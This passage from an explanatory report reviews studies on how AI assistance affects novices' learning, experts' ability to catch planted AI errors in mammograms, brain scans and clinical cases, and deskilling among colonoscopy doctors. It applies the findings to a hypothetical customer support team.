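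The Middlebury students who had AI write for them were unusual too. They had answered 43% of the questions correctly before they started, compared with 27% for those who used it for explanations. The grouping is also uncertain. A research assistant who read the chat logs counted seven students who had AI write for them, while an AI model given the same logs counted 18.

In the Trio experiment, the four people who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors took the longest and scored the lowest. The habit may have stopped them from learning, or they may have kept asking because they already understood less than the others.

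None of this affects the comparisons between whole groups, because AI access was assigned at random. The lower average in the Trio quiz and the higher one at Middlebury are therefore evidence about the effect of AI. To learn whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to randomly assign how they use it too. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that did this, for example by giving some learners a version that withholds answers or by requiring them to take notes. In four of the six, learners who were steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

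One of the two exceptions, a trial by Franco and colleagues, gave students written advice on how to learn with AI. The students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not improve. Fan helps to explain such cases by pointing out that researchers can assign a version of the tool but not the mental work people do with it. One novice can click through a series of hints without thinking, while another can check every line of a finished answer. These trials are therefore good evidence that some versions of a tool teach better than others, but less direct evidence of why.

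### Learning the subject or finishing the task

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the experiments asked people to do different things. At Middlebury, the researchers told students that their main task was to learn, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Most used the full 35 minutes, and on average AI did not shorten their studying. The programmers were paid a flat fee and had to finish quickly, and the fraction solvers' pay did not depend on correct answers.

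An experiment in Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, fits this account. Pupils with AI did worse in exams, but the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as pupils without AI scored the same. A support worker with a queue and a weekly target is in much the same position as the programmers, and will probably learn less from the assistant than a student with half an hour set aside to study.

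Whether novices learn may also depend on the kind of skill. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, which people can learn from a good explanation. Debugging and arithmetic take practice, and the AI did much of that practice for the learners. If so, an assistant could teach novices the refund rules but leave them worse at working out the problem behind a vague complaint. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the Middlebury students also wrote better essays a week later, and writing an argument takes practice too.

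AI can also comment on work that people do themselves. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan describes, 968 people practised empathetic communication while AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In the support team, novices could write their own replies to old complaints for the assistant to criticise. The criticism would have to be specific. In another trial that Fan cites, by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect on it.

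This account is inferred from studies that also differ in many other ways, because no experiment has varied the instructions, the kind of skill and the version of the tool together. Another limitation is that people in several of the trials were learning from a reliable source. The AI was right by design in the fraction and puzzle trials, and it could write correct code for both tasks in the Trio experiment. A novice whose assistant is wrong 5% of the time might learn some of its errors, or might learn to check its work.

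### What a trial lasting months would have to measure

The programmers took their quiz minutes after the task, and the Middlebury students returned after a week. Fan cites one experiment with a longer delay, in which Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. None of the people in these experiments were learning a job over months.

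A trial registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* is a better model for the workplace. Junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, both with and without AI, and repeat both tasks three months later. Independent raters score the work without knowing how it was produced. This appears to be the trial mentioned earlier, in which seniors' unaided work improved after a period of using AI but juniors' did not. The criticism task is the trial's most useful feature for oversight, because someone may learn to write a sound draft and still miss the flaw in another person's. The support manager would also need novices to write replies unaided and correct flawed ones.

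The tests should include requests the novices have never handled, to distinguish understanding from memory of the assistant's stock replies. The tests should also let people pass a difficult request to a colleague and record how often they do, since the fraction trials suggest that AI may affect willingness to try as well as ability. Fan proposes assigning people versions of the tool that give answers, hints or feedback, and linking each person's usage records, with consent, to their test results. The manager could then see whether novices with the hint version used the hints to think.

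Someone would have to watch the tests to make sure that novices don't use AI. In the first pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

Staff turnover is harder to deal with. At the software company, new workers with the assistant were less likely to leave. If AI retains struggling novices who would otherwise have quit, the AI group will contain more weak performers after six months, and its average score will fall even if nobody has learned less. The same distortion spoiled the first fraction trial. The employer could limit it by testing everyone every month or two and giving a final test to people who leave.

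A trial like this also needs many more people than the support team has. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the first Middlebury test, it would need about 200 novices in each group, and more if the employer randomised whole teams. With ten novices in each group, the support manager could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the loss in the Trio quiz. Small employers would have to run the trial together, using the same tests.

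## Are experienced staff better at catching AI's errors?

Experienced staff usually catch more of AI's errors than novices do, but their advantage varies greatly by task. In the best-known experiment, they still missed more than half of the errors. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can find scans with known answers and doctors at every career stage. The support manager has to judge how far this evidence applies to refund rules, because the case for giving the four veterans the assistant first depends on whether they notice its errors.

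### How researchers plant errors

Researchers start with cases whose right answers they know, such as old scans, and attach a suggestion to each one. They make some suggestions wrong and keep the rest correct so that people have a reason to trust the tool. They can then calculate the share of wrong suggestions each person catches.

To measure how much harm wrong suggestions do, researchers also need to know how people perform without any. Suppose a novice answers 80% of messages correctly when the assistant is right, 20% when it is wrong, and 50% when it is switched off. Wrong suggestions lower the novice's accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with working alone. The gap between correct and wrong suggestions is 60 points, but half of that comes from the help that correct suggestions give. If everyone in an experiment has the AI all the time, researchers can see who catches the most errors,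 but they can't tell people who deferred to the AI from people who would not have known the answer anyway.

### Mammograms with the wrong rating

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had supplied the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

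| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists corrected five or six of the twelve on average, and the inexperienced ones two or three. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. That group had only five people, so its true advantage over the inexperienced group when the suggestions were wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 38 percentage points.

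The moderately experienced radiologists caught only five points more than the inexperienced ones, which could easily be chance. They were, however, less inclined to follow suggestions that made a finding look more serious than it was. Even so, most of the benefit of experience seems to have come late in a career. In Anthropic's coding sessions, most of the advantage came at intermediate skill instead, so an employer can't assume that either pattern holds in another job.

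The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how many of the twelve they would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists have more reason to look carefully when the patient is real, but the frequent errors may have made these radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people followed automation into more mistakes when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The support team's veterans may therefore catch a smaller share of their assistant's errors if it is wrong 5% of the time than if it is wrong 30% of the time.

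### False alarms on brain scans

Experience gave much better protection in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine doctors read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms. Half of the scans contained at least one false alarm that the software had actually raised at a radiology practice.

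The table gives each group's results without the software and then with it. The first results column shows the share of falsely flagged spots that the doctors rated as certainly normal.

| Doctors (three per group) | False alarms rated certainly normal | Aneurysms found | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63%, then 23% | 69%, then 100% | 228, then 164 |
| Moderately experienced | 60%, then 47% | 97%, then 97% | 157, then 126 |
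| Very experienced | 63%, then 63% | 94%, then 97% | 154, then 118 |

The false alarms had no visible effect on the very experienced doctors, and the change among the moderately experienced could be due to chance. The inexperienced doctors, who had worked in neuroradiology for at most a year, were much more easily swayed. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they saw the same spots unaided.

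The newest doctors also gained most from the software. They missed about three in ten aneurysms without it and none with it. A missed aneurysm can kill, while an unnecessary scan costs money and causes worry, so a hospital could reasonably want its newest doctors to have the software despite the false alarms. The staff whose output improves most with AI can also be the worst at rejecting its errors.

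With three doctors in each group, one unusually sceptical person could account for much of the difference. The task may also have favoured experienced doctors. The software pointed to a particular spot, where a specialist could recognise a harmless loop in an artery. Sánchez argues that such output is easy to check. Rating a mammogram on a scale leaves more room for doubt, even for someone who has done it for 15 years. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pretend system in the mammogram study also highlighted areas of the image.

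People who know the AI is wrong may still not overrule it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. The support manager could create the same pressure by reprimanding veterans who wrongly reject a suggestion but excusing those who wrongly accept one.

### Problems that the AI does not flag

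The aneurysm study tested false alarms but not aneurysms that the software missed. Many of the doctors showed little concern about misses and assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very few.

Sánchez describes a small experiment that did test missed findings. Ten professional mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

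Experience may protect people less against this kind of mistake than against bad advice. Veterans can check a suggested refund rule against memory, but knowing what a dangerous complaint looks like doesn't help them if they only skim an unmarked message.

### Relying less on AI, or judging it better

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a pathology study, had more experts but gives a less clear answer. Twenty-eight pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

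The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that a type of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a specialist had been right alone and then followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29 assessments, a specialist had been wrong alone and then followed the AI to a right answer. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

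The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often people missed the AI's errors. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of 25%, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each specialist moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.51. They sorted the specialists into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and each step up was associated with a score 0.06 lower. People in the top band would score about 0.18 lower than those in the bottom band, though the bottom band had only two people.

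This is evidence that experienced people rely on AI less, but not that they judge it better, because the score covers both good and bad advice. A pathologist who moves less towards every suggestion will follow fewer wrong ones but also benefit less from the right ones. Alibaba's best-rated support workers also adopted fewer of the assistant's suggestions, but they were not noticeably better at picking out the doubtful ones.

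Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the specialists moved further towards the AI's estimates, with an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without it. They did not change right answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did, their new answers were about 28 percentage points from the truth, rather than 19.

Reviews of the wider research leave this question open. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which covers AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. But in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies of AI recommendations had conflicting results on whether experts in a field show automation bias at all.

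### Practice with AI and training in its use

People who have used AI tools before might catch more errors whatever their seniority, because they have seen the tools fail. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine American states read cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none, and the clinicians chose the treatment. They all did three cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions.

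On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures the harm directly. Clinicians without AI still missed the right treatment 38% of the time, so many of these mistakes would have happened anyway.

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before and by 12 among those who had not. The difference by medical training was larger. Accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, so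 their three-point advantage may come from medical knowledge rather than experience with the tools.

Practice with AI may matter more when the tool withholds an answer. About half of the clinicians had a version that hid predictions likely to be wrong and showed a message saying that the model deferred to them. With this version, people new to AI left patients untreated 13 percentage points more often than people working without AI. Among those who had used AI before, the increase was only 2 points. The newcomers may have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition. A support assistant that offers no suggestion on a rare topic could similarly mislead novices into concluding that the company has no rule about it.

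People with formal training in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor was given six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For a randomly chosen group, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a drop of 14 percentage points from 84.9%, but describes it as the effect of using AI, which was available to both groups.

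This trial is the closest test of how doctors handle wrong advice from a chatbot, and because it assigned doctors randomly, it is good evidence that the errors caused the harm. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, and it wasn't designed to compare junior doctors with senior ones. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Training that covers only AI's weaknesses may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people treat advice in general.

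### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed AI's wrong advice less than half as often as other young people. They compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person looked at images of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs.

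In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI and scores in practice rounds.

The cadets were students of about 22, so the study tests the effect of training, not seniority. It's also hard to tell whether their military training made the difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about the score expected from guessing between two answers. The adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of whether someone has understood the task. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people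 had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Within the sample, however, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. If the support manager tells staff that the assistant is reliable on password resets and poor on payroll tax, people who know the job may make better use of that information.

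### Rejecting correct advice

Someone who rejects every suggestion from an AI assistant never accepts a bad one, but gets no benefit from the assistant either. So a test of oversight also has to count the correct suggestions that people reject.

Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 replies and 50 of them are wrong. A worker who spots a wrong draft always replaces it with a correct reply, but a worker who rejects a correct draft writes a wrong replacement 10% of the time. The table compares three imaginary workers.

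| Worker | AI errors sent to customers | Correct drafts rejected | New errors introduced | Total wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting: catches 20% of errors, rejects 2% of correct drafts | 40 | 19 | 2 | 42 |
| Sceptical: catches 50%, rejects 20% | 25 | 190 | 19 | 44 |
| Discerning: catches 50%, rejects 2% | 25 | 19 | 2 | 27 |

The sceptical worker catches far more of the AI's errors than the trusting one but still sends out slightly more wrong replies. This result depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, the sceptical worker would send out about 164 wrong replies and the trusting one about 241. Indiscriminate scepticism works less well as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to reject.

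There is a good deal of evidence that experienced people reject too much advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that experts tend to discount advice even when it is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

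In their own experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. The researchers attribute this to the accumulating effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some of the decisions. However, the participants rated their own expertise, and nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. The result is therefore about confidence, and some of the twenty novices may be more confident than the veterans.

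Doctors also seem to have failed to use good advice from AI in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked poor questions and never received the correct answers. The trial did not measure which of these happened.

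The cadet study's figures on how often people rejected correct AI advice are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%. But the number of rounds behind these figures is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the person and the AI already agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

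The scan studies are better evidence that experience can help people tell when AI is wrong. In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not sway the very experienced doctors, yet they found 97% of the real aneurysms with the software, so they can't have been ignoring it when it was right. In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists caught the most errors and were as accurate as everyone else when the suggestions were right. These are small groups in one medical specialty, but they did better than someone who doubted every suggestion would have done. This gives the support manager a reason to expect veterans to be better checkers on requests they have handled many times, but a much weaker reason to trust them on the payroll product that the company launches next spring.

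### Code and long documents

The people in these experiments judged a scan, a patient's treatment, a rough percentage or the shape of an aircraft. None of them had to check a program or a 20-page report written by an AI agent, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to such work.

Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis written by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently. If this is also true of checking an agent's report, experience could matter more than it did with scans, because a novice could not redo the reasoning. An experienced programmer knows that code that handles dates often fails at the end of a month, and can check that part first.

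Experience helps only if people use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and a long report is harder to verify than a mark on a scan. In the exercise on predicting which employees would leave, three of the eight experts did not use their experience and delegated nearly everything to the agent.

An employer could test its own staff by having a specialist correct a dozen agent-written reports, then planting a few serious faults in half of them. Novices and veterans would review the reports as part of their normal work, without knowing which contained faults. Without the six sound reports, a reviewer who objected to every page would get a perfect score.

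## Do experienced staff lose skill when they use AI?

Relying on the four veterans to check the assistant makes sense only if they stay as good at the job as they were when it arrived. The best evidence on whether experienced people keep their skills comes from studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. A Polish study found that these doctors got worse at working without AI, but a Japanese study and a Norwegian one found no such decline.

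### Why colonoscopy makes a good test

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and watches a screen for polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

Clinics already record each doctor's detection rate, usually as the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate). Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Some clinics also do part of their examinations with the software off, so researchers can track how doctors perform without it during ordinary work.

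The detection rate doesn't show what share of the patients' adenomas doctors found, because nobody knows how many there were. A low rate may mean that the doctor searched carelessly or that the patients had few adenomas. The detection rate also doesn't show whether doctors reject the software's false alarms. It is most relevant to errors of omission, because a doctor who has become worse at searching unaided will probably miss more of the growths that the software fails to mark.

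### The decline in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The clinics introduced the AI software in late 2021. It then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

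The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and a gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.009). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. This study appears to be the source of Bengio and colleagues' example of clinicians who became worse at finding tumours.

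The doctors' rate fell by about a fifth. If a catch rate of 60% in the support team fell by the same proportion, to 47%, the number of wrong replies reaching customers would rise from 20 to about 26 in every 1,000.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, but this doesn't show how their eyes move once the AI is off. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of practice forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. If they lost attention instead, they could probably recover much faster than someone who has to relearn a skill.

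### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The results from days with AI cast some doubt on the idea that the doctors got worse. On those days, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. This smaller gap could be chance. But in a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2).

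Both rates would be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on. The study can't separate these explanations. The second would be more worrying than the headline result, because it would mean doctors with AI found less than they used to find alone.

The mix of patients probably changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI.

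In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. This is a serious gap because the clinics were suddenly doing many more examinations, and a doctor in a hurry finds less with or without AI. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

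The decline was also very uneven, as the unaided detection rates at the four clinics show.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the drift back towards the average that also complicated the Alibaba figures. Without clinic 3, the combined rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that chance could explain much more easily. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

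The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (in 1.2% of patients, up from 0.8%). If they did miss more growths, they mostly missed the less dangerous ones.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. They argue that doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else, so this is only a possibility. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

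### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

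The researchers divided the doctors into strong detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived, and weak detectors, who had found them in fewer. They then tracked each group with a running total that rises when doctors find more adenomas than expected and falls when they find fewer. In examinations without AI, the strong detectors improved over the three years and the weak ones showed no significant change.

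This is reassuring about long-term use, but it doesn't show that AI taught the strong detectors anything. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that worked entirely without AI. If strong detectors would have improved faster without AI, the study could not have detected that. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre with no such comparison group, and the editorial itself notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

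Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different concern about the Japanese results. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it, and they found more large adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Similarly, a veteran in the support team might correct the wording of every suggested reply but overlook a customer who describes a fire.

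The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think it more likely that the matching missed differences between the two groups of patients. This is plausible, but if the matching failed on something as important as cancer, it may have failed on other things too. They also report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. In two groups of 2,356, 31 cases would be 1.3%, not 1.8%, so the true gap may be smaller than the percentages suggest.

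### Before, during and after AI in Norway

The Norwegian study is the only one of the three that took the AI away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000.

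Norway's national registry records examinations before laboratory results are available, so the study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

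The inexperienced doctors found clearly more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but their patients were older by then, and they were seeing fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, almost none of the increase remained. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

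Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change, but their results are compatible with a fair amount of change. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of finding a polyp in two periods, with 1 meaning no difference. For experienced doctors after AI, the ratio was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that range corresponds to rates of about 23% to 31%, so the change could be anywhere from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. For inexperienced doctors, the range runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of nearly seven.

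The equivalent ratio in Poland was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. A fall as large as the Polish average therefore looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but the two ranges overlap, and a smaller real decline would fit both studies. By the standard formula, a true five-point fall had about a three-in-four chance of reaching statistical significance among the experienced doctors and less than an even chance among the inexperienced ones. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after AI, so the other four supplied nearly all the data.

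Results varied widely among the six experienced doctors. Three ended up lower than they began and three higher. One fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though on only 47 examinations. An employer with four experienced staff could easily see one of them get much worse while the average stayed the same.

The flat result for the inexperienced doctors is also hard to interpret. About 17 months passed between their first and last periods, and if they would normally have improved in that time, the flat result could mean that they missed some learning. They may not have been likely to improve, however, because Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies. There is no way to tell without comparing them with similar doctors who never had AI.

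### Why the studies may not contradict each other

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a broad review of AI in detecting the disease, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Part of the inconsistency comes from timing, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' skill while they were still using AI on other days, and the Norwegians' after they had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may appear during regular use and fade once doctors stop using AI.

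If so, the Polish result is more relevant to most employers. The veterans on the support team will use the assistant every day, without a break to check whether their skills come back. They will then have to manage without it during an outage, or notice a mistake it failed to flag.

The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skill because they never relied on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing. Similarly, in a trial described in heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, ten doctors who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

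Other strong doctors do gain from AI, however. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that detection rates at hospitals for American military veterans rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after AI became available. Doctors with high rates beforehand gained about as much as those with low ones. An employer therefore can't assume that experienced staff will keep their skills because they ignore the tool.

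The Japanese and Polish results are harder to reconcile, because in Japan the strong detectors improved without AI, while in Poland detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Regression to the mean, or the change in patients, may explain the Polish pattern. Neither study is enough to conclude that the best staff are especially likely or unlikely to lose skill.

### What happens to trainees

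The evidence that AI helps trainees while they are using it is much stronger. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients in total. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 46.2% of patients, compared with 38.2% without it. After weighting the trials, the researchers estimated a gain of 6.9 percentage points, or one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 examinations.

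Participants in the trials ranged from complete beginners to independent doctors who had done up to 2,000 colonoscopies, and the gain from AI did not shrink steadily with experience. AI did not increase the number of advanced adenomas they found, but the trials had too few cases to rule out a benefit.

In one of the five trials, from Hong Kong, trainees with AI removed harmless growths at a rate of 52.1%, compared with 35.0% for those without it. They probably accepted many of the software's false alarms, as the newest doctors did in the study of brain aneurysms.

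All of these trials measured detection with the AI on, so they don't show how well the trainees would do alone later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each doctor did after training, for three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it.

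Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although more than a third of the timings were missing. Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to look more thoroughly.

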